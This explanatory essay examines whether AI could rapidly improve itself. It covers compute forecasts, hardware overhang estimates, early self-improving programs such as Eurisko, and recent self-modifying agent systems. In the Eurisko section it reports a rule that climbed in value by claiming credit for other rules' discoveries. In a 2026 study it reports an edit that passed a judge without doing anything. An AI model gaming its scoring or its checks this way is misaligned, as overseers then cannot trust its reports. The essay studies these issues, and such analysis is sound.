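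A 44-fold gain in seven years means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress on a transformative model, because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers can work on directly. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her forecast.

Cotra's largest error was her assumption about algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of her forecasts with Epoch AI's later data. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. She was much closer on spending and on the price of computing. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the way measured progress varies, about tenfold, with the difficulty of the task. On its account, researchers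 had already found most of the possible savings on AlexNet-level image recognition, but many remained on the hardest problems of the day. If so, algorithms have no single rate of progress, and a figure from one benchmark may be badly wrong for another.

Changing such assumptions moves the date by decades. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research altered several of Cotra's inputs and got a median of 2036. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept her training requirements but allowed larger budgets and let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. Many people in the field now expect that date too, but their agreement is weak confirmation, because forecasters may unintentionally adjust their inputs until the result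 matches the prevailing opinion, a suspicion Astral Codex Ten had raised earlier.

To see how falling requirements affect a hardware forecast, suppose that training some fixed capability takes 10³⁰ operations today and the largest affordable run is 10²⁶. At Epoch AI's rates, as given in Crox's comparison, algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year and the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Largest affordable run |
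|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |

The largest run reaches the required amount of compute shortly before the end of the fourth year, when that requirement has fallen to a seventieth of the original estimate. A run of 10³⁰ operations is more than seven years away, so anyone waiting for one would miss the event by over three years. If the largest run instead stays at 10²⁶ operations, the capability still comes within reach after 8.4 years, and the hardware statistics don't change when it does. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the same wait would be 35 years.

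This arithmetic assumes that every new idea just reduces the compute needed for the same training run. Davidson explicitly makes the same simplification. He assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough with the ideas of 2020, and that better software only reduces that amount. Yudkowsky's example from 2006 suggests that some ideas do more than reduce the compute needed, and a forecast that relies on a steady reduction will miss them.

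Recent models have also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor from earlier that year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judges in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 probably doesn't rest on a substantially better pretrained model, meaning the network after it has learned from a large body of text. Redwood takes this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from more pretraining than from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. One pair of models can't show that scale has stopped mattering, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. But METR has since found that growth in compute doesn't account for the recent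 acceleration in AI progress.

### How far a hardware figure goes

Hardware figures are most useful for ruling things out, because a particular method can't be carried out without enough hardware. Blue Gene/L would have needed 1,900 years to train a large language model with today's methods, so in 2005 there was good reason to believe that nobody was about to train one by anything like those methods. But there could be a method that needs less computation, so a hardware figure can't guarantee that a capability is far away.

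A hardware estimate can also give a rough latest date, as Karnofsky uses it, if the expensive method would work and the data for it exist. That date is uncertain by a decade or more. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, and effective compute would take almost 13 years to cross that range if it grew 10.7-fold a year, or 23 years if it grew 3.6-fold. It would probably take longer in practice, since no company can keep multiplying its spending for that long.

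The first premise of the bootstrap argument was that human-level software soon follows once hardware suffices. If "suffices" means enough to run a human-level system, then by Moravec's estimate hardware has sufficed for about two decades, and the premise has already failed. If it means enough to train such a system with existing methods, the premise is close to true by definition, since somebody only has to pay for the training run. But then nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether it suffices, because that also depends on what researchers know how to do. Years of surplus computing power, known as a hardware overhang, could still greatly affect what happens after the first human-level system exists.

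## What would plentiful hardware change once a human-level system existed?

If computers are plentiful when somebody builds the first human-level system, its owner can run a great many copies almost immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can switch to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. If the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, the first systems are rare.

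The number of human-level systems that existing hardware could run depends on how much computation each one needs. If each needed 10²¹ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run three copies. Three more good researchers would hardly matter to a company that already has thousands. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, the same chips could have run more than 30 million copies.

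Scarcity might not last long, though. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that covers three copies would cover about 500 two years later. The figure comes from benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, so the cost of research ability may fall at a different rate.

### Other meanings of "overhang"

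People use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" for several different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that friends asked to define the term most often said it meant that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this meaning because the amount of hardware needed depends on the methods used. It suggests using the term for how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

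The post's definition of overhang can give the opposite answer to AI Impacts' definition. Suppose a company puts all its chips into one training run and can't get any more. It has no overhang in the post's sense, because it can't scale the run up. But when the run ends, the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the new model, which is a large overhang in AI Impacts' sense.

A reader of the post suggested yet another meaning, the amount of extra intelligence that better software could get from the compute that produced the first human-level system. That amount could be large even if every chip in the world were already in use. AI Impacts' meaning is the right one for asking how many copies could start work immediately.

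### Counting the copies

The basic calculation is a division:

copies = computing capacity available for running models ÷ capacity that each copy uses

A copy that works faster uses more capacity, so a company can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. In either case, the equivalent number of human staff is the number of copies multiplied by the human working days of work each copy does in a day.

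OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100's rated speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a less exact arithmetic that suits running models. Getting from chips to researchers takes four more assumptions:

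- OpenAI uses 44% of its capacity to run models. This was the share that Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), when the company had fewer chips.
- The chips reach 10% of their rated speed when they generate text. Epoch AI allows anything from 5% to 30%.
- Each token takes 200 billion operations. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is 100 to 600 billion, and it had to estimate the model's size.
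- A researcher's working day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens. Chan and colleagues take this from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models wrote that much on average in runs of up to eight hours. They allow for an error of ten times in either direction.

With these numbers, OpenAI has 1.5 × 10²⁰ usable operations a second for running models. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ operations a second, so OpenAI could run 15 million copies. Each copy would write 4.3 million tokens every 24 hours, equivalent to 8.6 human working days. Together they would do the work of about 130 million researchers.

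If the copies instead wrote 500 tokens a second, there would be 1.5 million of them, each doing 86 days' work in a day. The total work would be the same in theory, but chips usually generate text less efficiently when they serve fewer copies at higher speed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rated speed | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Operations per token | 600 billion | 200 billion | 100 billion |
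| Tokens a day, whole company | 11 trillion | 65 trillion | 390 trillion |
| Tokens per researcher-day | 5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Equivalent researchers | 2 million | 130 million | 8 billion |

The high case gives a research staff of roughly everyone on Earth, so only the lower end of the calculation is useful. The low case uses the most pessimistic value in every row and still gives a research staff about as large as the workforce of the world's largest employer. It uses computing capacity from late 2025, and Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year.

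Chan and colleagues do a shorter version of this calculation in their supplementary material. They estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, close to the low case here, and divide by 500,000 tokens per researcher per day to get 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, and the "at least millions" in their main text refers to the low end.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It combined estimates based on chips and on the number of ChatGPT messages. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. For the chips counted above, that comes to 4.6 million experts working eight-hour days.

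These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Chan and colleagues follow Epoch AI's method and use the same benchmark as Milkweed to convert tokens into human work.

### What a human-level copy would cost

The most important assumption is that a human-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. At 500,000 tokens a day and 200 billion operations a token, a day of research takes 10¹⁷ operations. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a human brain does that much computing in 100 seconds. Epoch AI got only about 100,000 workers when it divided OpenAI's computing capacity by this brain estimate instead of counting tokens.

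Language models may need that much less computation than brains, but part of the gap probably exists because a model that uses 500,000 tokens on a benchmark task hasn't done everything a top researcher does in a day. A system that could do all of it might be much larger, or might generate far more tokens before each decision.

Long projects also take more chip time per token, because the model has to keep fetching the record of its earlier work from memory, and the chips often wait for that data instead of calculating. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario by the AI Futures Project, therefore bases its count of research agents on how fast chips can move data.

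If all this made a day's work take a hundred times as much compute, Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers would become 200,000, still far more than any AI company employs. The work would have to take several thousand times as much compute before the copies only equalled the existing staff. The first human-level system could conceivably need that much, but the overhang would be unimportant only if the requirement stayed that high.

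### Why progress would not speed up as much

Extra researchers would often duplicate each other's work. If 1,000 researchers each picked one of 1,000 ideas worth testing at random, they would test about 632 different ideas. Ten thousand researchers would test nearly all 1,000, so ten times the staff would test only about 1.6 times as many ideas.

Researchers don't choose projects at random, and copies could keep a shared list of their work. But copies of one model may share tastes and blind spots. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, warns that parallel projects risk rediscovering the same innovations. It adds that groups working on the same problem with AI will probably use different strategies and prompts, so combining their approaches can still be worthwhile. That benefit shrinks if all the groups are copies of one model with similar instructions.

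Some work also has to be done in order. A project might take one researcher 100 days, with 90 days of work that can be split up and 10 that can't, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Ninety researchers could finish it in 11 days, but a million would still need slightly more than 10.

Unlike extra copies, faster copies can shorten the 10 days. Copies that think ten times as fast can finish 10 days of thinking in one, but they don't shorten the wait for an experiment. So a company with plenty of hardware would probably run some copies as fast as it could, even if this reduced the total amount of work done.

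Chan and colleagues argue that the speed-up could still be substantial, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is a good reason to think labour matters now, but it is weaker evidence about adding people, since the most valuable projects presumably get staff first and the ten-thousandth researcher works on something less promising. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. A company that could copy its best researcher would therefore gain much more than one that could copy an average one.

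### Chips that are already busy

Today's AI chips don't fit the simplest picture of a hardware overhang, in which computers that were idle, or doing payroll and weather forecasts, are suddenly put to better use. Companies already buy these chips to train and run AI, and they can't get enough. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even the nearly $700 billion the largest cloud companies expect to invest this year won't buy enough compute to meet demand.

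Hardware already in use can still count as an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, as long as its owners can switch it to other work. By switching, they would give up whatever the chips were producing before.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives some idea of that cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and at least two-thirds went to training, research and internal use. Serving customers brought in $16.3 billion, so Anthropic would lose about $7 of revenue for each dollar of computing it moved from customers to research.

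It could do this quickly, since the company describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". But moving everything would increase the computing available for training and research by only about half. OpenAI could slightly more than double the number of copies in the calculation above by running models on every chip it has, but that would leave no chips for training or for the experiments its new researchers wanted to run.

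A much smaller shift in capacity would greatly expand the research staff. Without buying any chips, OpenAI could redirect a tenth of the capacity it uses for running models and gain the equivalent of about 200,000 researchers in the low case, or 2 million by Chan and colleagues' central figure. Customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits on use.

There is more hardware outside the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half. If OpenAI could rent all the rest, it would have seven to ten times as much. It would have to outbid everyone already using those chips, though, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. Nor does it necessarily control every machine that runs its models. Microsoft runs some of them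 for its own customers, on hardware that OpenAI may not be able to reassign. (The 1.74 million chips probably don't include these.)

So there is still a large overhang, unless a human-level system turns out to be thousands of times more expensive to run than today's models. But the system's arrival might be less sudden than the old picture suggests, because its predecessors would already be running on the chips, and some would already be doing research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, replacing millions of nearly human-level copies with human-level ones might be a modest improvement.

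The increase in the number of copies doing research could be very large, depending on how much supervision earlier models needed. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and each can supervise 20 copies. It can then use only 100,000 copies for research, even if its chips could run more. A new model that was only a little better, but good enough to work without supervision, would remove that limit. The company could then put millions of copies to work on research as fast as it was willing to divert chips from serving customers.

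## Why did earlier self-improving programs stall?

Millions of copies of a human-level system could do a lot of research, but the bootstrap argument also depends on them continuing to find improvements. Programmers have tried to write self-improving programs since the early days of AI, but for half a century every attempt stalled at a low level.

In 1950, Turing estimated that sixty programmers as productive as himself could write an adult-level mind in fifty years, if they threw nothing away. To save work, he proposed writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that the teaching would take about as much effort as bringing up a human child. He didn't expect to write a good child program at the first attempt, so a human experimenter, rather than the program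 itself, would try variations and keep the ones that learned best.

Five years later, the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Its authors wrote only that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that people had already suggested some ways to do it. Hall, who quotes both texts, thought researchers then spent fifty years on the laborious option Turing had wanted to avoid, and so came close to building minds with everything except the ability to learn and grow. (Today's language models are closer to the child machine, since a fairly short program learns most of what it knows from text.)

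### AM and Eurisko

The closest attempts were two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, which he wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, explored mathematics. Lenat gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for finding new ones. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how interesting it looked, and worked on the best. Once it had the concept of divisors, a rule that suggested looking at extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. AM couldn't prove anything, but it went on to conjecture that every number is a product of primes in only one way and that even numbers are sums of two primes.

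Lenat's program AM stalled because its rules suited sets and simple arithmetic, and it could not write better rules for the areas it had reached. His next program, Eurisko, could therefore edit its own rules as well as its concepts. Its best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Eurisko's fleet won the American championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had looked through the program's results each morning and discarded the bad ideas, and he gave himself 60% of the credit.

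Eurisko's rules could also gain value without producing anything useful. Lenat had arranged for rules to gain value when they produced good discoveries, but one rule rose to the top by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. He had to put part of the program where Eurisko couldn't change it.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the stall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts through small changes to the code. For example, a test of whether two lists are identical compares their first items and then repeats the test on the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes often gave sensible results because Lisp is close to mathematics and the definitions were short. Changing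 longer definitions gave mostly nonsense, and the rules of thumb were longer still. For Eurisko, Lenat had to break each rule into many small labelled parts before small changes became useful again.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a search becomes impractical. Suppose each part of a definition has ten possible replacements, and an improvement requires three changes at once. A definition with five parts has 10,000 such combinations, few enough for a computer to try, but one with a hundred parts has about 160 million. Each success makes the program longer, so the next is harder to find unless somebody invents a better way to write the program down. Lenat did that for Eurisko, which couldn't do it for itself.

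### The bootstrap fallacy

Failures like these led many people in AI and cognitive science to dismiss unbounded self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that no program built so far could improve itself without limit, but asked whether any possible program could. He pointed out that building an equal is a weaker ability than improving without limit. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one.

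Animals provide one argument that unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but could never build a chimp-level AI, and humans may have a limit too. Hall replied that humans look like an exception. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than ours, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, while ours has let us spread across the planet. He took this as a sign that our ancestors had acquired a general ability to learn. This is weak evidence that the ability has no limit, because we would see the same history if there were a limit that humans had not yet reached.

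The record of AI programs is a second argument, and the calculation above is one reason to take it seriously. But the early stalls are little evidence of where a much larger system would stop, because the computers of AM's time were far slower than even Moravec's estimate for the brain.

A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's preference for some rules over others. A learner needs this bias to predict anything, because countless rules fit any given set of examples. A strong bias lets it learn quickly, but only where the bias is right, while a weaker bias applies more generally but makes learning too slow for large problems. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful is too narrow to keep improving indefinitely.

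One of Hall's replies was that evolution never got stuck as AM did. But evolution had the advantage of a test that kept changing, which AM lacked. For example, when predators became faster, prey that had been fast enough to escape no longer were.

Another reply came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines because he wanted to know how a machine could get past what he called the "complexity barrier". A factory is normally more complicated than anything it makes, so one might expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann's design avoids this as follows:

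1. A general-purpose constructor builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes.
2. A copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them.
3. If the instructions describe the constructor and the copier, the machine builds another of itself and gives it the copied instructions.
4. If somebody adds a useful part to the instructions, the offspring has that part and passes it on.

Living cells reproduce in much this way, so the barrier isn't absolute. Hall suggested that a mind might similarly contain a general "concept constructor". But knowing that something is possible doesn't tell us how hard it is to build. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that biologists have been trying for seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, with cells as a working example, and have produced only some of the components.

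Hall thought the most convincing reply was the example of the scientific community. A scientist has limited memory, grows old and gets set in their ways of thinking, but science as a whole has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Different scientists have different biases, so the community can try many of them and keep those that fit the world. If people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, which should be able to keep improving.

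This is a good answer to the argument from bias, though it doesn't show that improvement would be fast. Science has grown exponentially, as Hall says, but the number of scientists and their budgets have grown too, and scientists have had the whole world to experiment on.

### Secretaries and truck drivers

Hall concluded that unlimited feedback would begin only once there was a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than many people imagined. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI.

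Hall's prediction about programmers has failed, at least for systems so far. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Hall had extrapolated from the state of each subfield in 2007, but programming turned out to suit language models unusually well. They have an enormous amount of code to learn from, and a computer can check much of what they write by running it.

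This removes one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. If the first human-level AIs had only had the skills of a secretary, somebody would have had to teach them programming and then research before they could improve themselves. Now a system that reaches human level overall will probably have been a good programmer for years.

His condition could still be right, since research also involves choosing what to work on and recognising a good result. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, argues in an interview with Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the main obstacle to autonomy is that models are poor at evaluating their own work. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that Claude leads about a quarter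 of Anthropic's model research, but under human supervision.

Hall's community would be much easier to assemble now than he expected. He thought it would take one of the world's ten or so best supercomputers, running full time, to run an AI roughly equal to one person. Today a single company might run millions of copies of one model, but those copies may lack the different biases that made a community valuable to Hall.

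### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each round, it chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system tested the copy and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from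 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to cope with long texts, and a form of peer review.

The underlying language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents never changed. Zhang and colleagues left training new models for later because of the cost. The fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably limited the gains. In 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench for that model with a simple agent of its own. The two tests weren't identical, but 80 rounds of self-modification seem to have brought a deliberately basic agent roughly to the level a few engineers had already reached by hand.

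Eighty rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a later system that scored higher with less computing time by favouring agents likely to have good descendants. One of its agents matched the best human-designed ones on a related benchmark. *Dalek* (2026) cites a less favourable comparison, in which evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computation for each task.

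*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examines how self-improvement slows down. Over 13 rounds, an AI system proposed two edits a round to the code around a small model. In three rounds, a judge rejected both. One edit that passed switched on a self-check whose instructions file didn't exist, so the edit did nothing. The judge couldn't tell it from an edit that worked but made no difference.

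### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it. In each round, a language model alters the higher-scoring programs found so far, and an automatic evaluator scores the new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

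Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one heavily used piece of the Gemini models' code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google Cloud adds that better scheduling recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so these improvements create a real but weak feedback loop.

AlphaEvolve made part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%, so that part must have accounted for only about 5% of the total. Even if it took no time at all, a 90-day training run would finish less than five days early. To keep reducing the training time, the system has to find new parts to improve, and it would take 69 savings of 1% to halve it. Neither company has published a series of results that would show whether the savings are continuing at that rate.

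### A-Evolve-Training

An Amazon system went further and changed how a model learns. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model without human help. Post-training is further training that gives an existing model particular skills, in this case solving logic puzzles for a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the training data and settings, ran the training and reported the scores. Another agent then rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

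The agents could not change the starting model, the original training code, the evaluation or a set of permanent rules. The table gives the scores on the team's internal test and on the competition's leaderboard.

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The leaderboard gains fell from 0.02 a round to 0.01, but that could be chance, because there were only four rounds and the scores were rounded. Shi and colleagues also trained models of 120 and 550 billion parameters this way, but had no human result to compare them with.

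In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record by training heavily on the kind of puzzle with the weakest results, but the leaderboard score barely changed. Their next instructions were to distrust the internal test. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The change was useful, and Eurisko would have benefited from something similar. But the system's permanent rules already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores, so people had supplied much of the idea.

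Smaller improvements are harder to verify. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) gives the example of a chess program that wins 5,050 games out of 10,000 against its predecessor. Ignoring draws, a program would do at least that well against an equal opponent about one time in six. Being reasonably sure of such a small advantage takes about 40,000 games, and an advantage half as large takes four times as many. Chess games take little compute, but each repeat in Amazon's system was a full training run, and by the second round random variation was already large enough to hide small gains.

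The team's first design imitated a human research group, with specialists in data, training and evaluation passing work to one another. It failed, partly because hidden errors built up as agents relied on each other's unfinished results. Identical agents that started afresh each round did better. This weakens Hall's case if a community of machines has to resemble a human one, but the eight agents did explore different ideas and pool their findings, which is the part of science he cared about most.

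Each round of training the 30-billion-parameter model started again from the same human-checked files, and no trained model ran the next round. When a model trains on its own output, the gains can fade quickly. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to use software tools from examples it had generated itself. It improved in all three rounds, but by less each time. The suggested explanation is that the model had become confident, so it had less to learn from its own examples.

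### A better product or a better improver

All three systems produced something better than they started with. For bootstrapping, the process that makes the improvements must also get better. A student whose score on one exam keeps rising may be getting better at learning, or she may only be learning that exam, and you can't tell which from her scores alone.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" for whether a system has become better at improving programs. You give an early improver and a later one the same program to work on, with the same budget, and compare the results. If the later improver produces a better program, it has become better at improving. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, they found 26 that claimed a better improver, and only four of those had compared improvers in this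 way.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so letting the agents change themselves helped over the whole run. But the two versions soon had different agents to modify, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from agents that were better at making modifications or from better agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since modifying itself is a coding task, but fixing a bug that somebody has described is easier than deciding what to improve in an agent.

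A later system called Hyperagents, whose improver (the part that proposes changes) can also rewrite itself, comes closer to a swap test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that it scored 0.372 on a task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, compared with 0.213 when the improver stayed fixed. When the improvers were then moved to a new subject, grading olympiad mathematics, and no longer allowed to change, they produced a gain of 0.630, while the original improver produced none. This is good evidence that they had learned something general about making improvements.

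In September 2026, researchers in China published a preprint proposing a five-level scale for self-improving AI, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* People still lead most of the development at the lower levels. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) credits the scale to Duan and colleagues and describes it as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini belongs near the bottom, since people choose the target and the test. Hyperagents could be placed at the top level, though it is far less useful to Google than a 1% saving on training. The scale ranks systems by what they change, so a high rank doesn't imply large or lasting gains.

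How much an improver can gain also depends on the model it uses. In STOP, an earlier experiment that *Dalek* describes, a program for improving other programs worked on its own code. Its results improved from round to round with GPT-4 but worsened with weaker models. So a loop that fails with one model may work with the next, and the failures of AM and Eurisko are a poor guide to what stronger systems can do. But one successful swap test shows only that an improver got better once. To show that the gains compound, Chen and colleagues would want repeated swap tests in which each new improver beats the last by a growing margin.

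## When does the feedback loop speed up instead of fading?

Even if every new improver beats the last, the loop can fade, because each improvement uses up an idea and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Bostrom described this contest with a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort depends on how many researchers they hire. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work itself, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If we measure recalcitrance by the effort needed for a 1% improvement, the loop speeds up when effort grows faster than recalcitrance and fades when effort grows more slowly.

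The ratio is close to true by definition, so we can't use it to predict which of these will happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence about what returns a mind gets from using its thinking to build better minds. He pointed out that curves of technological progress, such as the regular doubling of transistors per chip, came from researchers whose brains stayed the same. In a feedback loop the researchers would improve too, so extending those curves could be badly misleading.

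Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and there is no obvious sign that the later gains in intelligence took much longer to evolve than the earlier ones. He took this to mean that the returns on better minds don't diminish steeply. But nobody knows how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence at each stage. If the pressure rose as our ancestors came to depend on tools and language, the gains could have stayed steady even as further improvement became much harder.

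### From papers to an equation

Software research has left better records than evolution. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple example to explain what to look for in those records. A computer runs a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs half as much computation, so the same computer can run two copies.

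Suppose the next halving takes 6 papers, which two copies write in three months. If the following one takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the number of copies keeps doubling. If the two halvings instead take 3 papers and then 4.5, the copies finish the first in a month and a half and the second in just over a month, so progress speeds up. The threshold between the two cases is a doubling in the number of papers each time, because the work then grows exactly as fast as the number of copies.

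The economist Charles Jones published a more general equation for this balance in 1995, to explain economic growth, and many recent models of the loop use it. Applied to software, it is

g = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

*S* is the efficiency of the software, *g* is its growth rate, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises it by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a given amount of labour can achieve halves each time *S* doubles. In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is optimisation power and S^β is recalcitrance.

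As long as people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *L*, and absorbing the proportion into the constant, gives

g = c · S^λ · S^(−β) = c · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists summarise this with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles, and the loop speeds up if r is above 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the other. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold but otherwise different values.)

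### Ten doublings

To see how much r matters, take λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months. At r = 1.5 the calculation runs as follows:

1. Since r = λ/β, β is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds.
2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is 2^(1/3), or 1.26.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 1 ÷ 1.26, or 79%, as long as the last.
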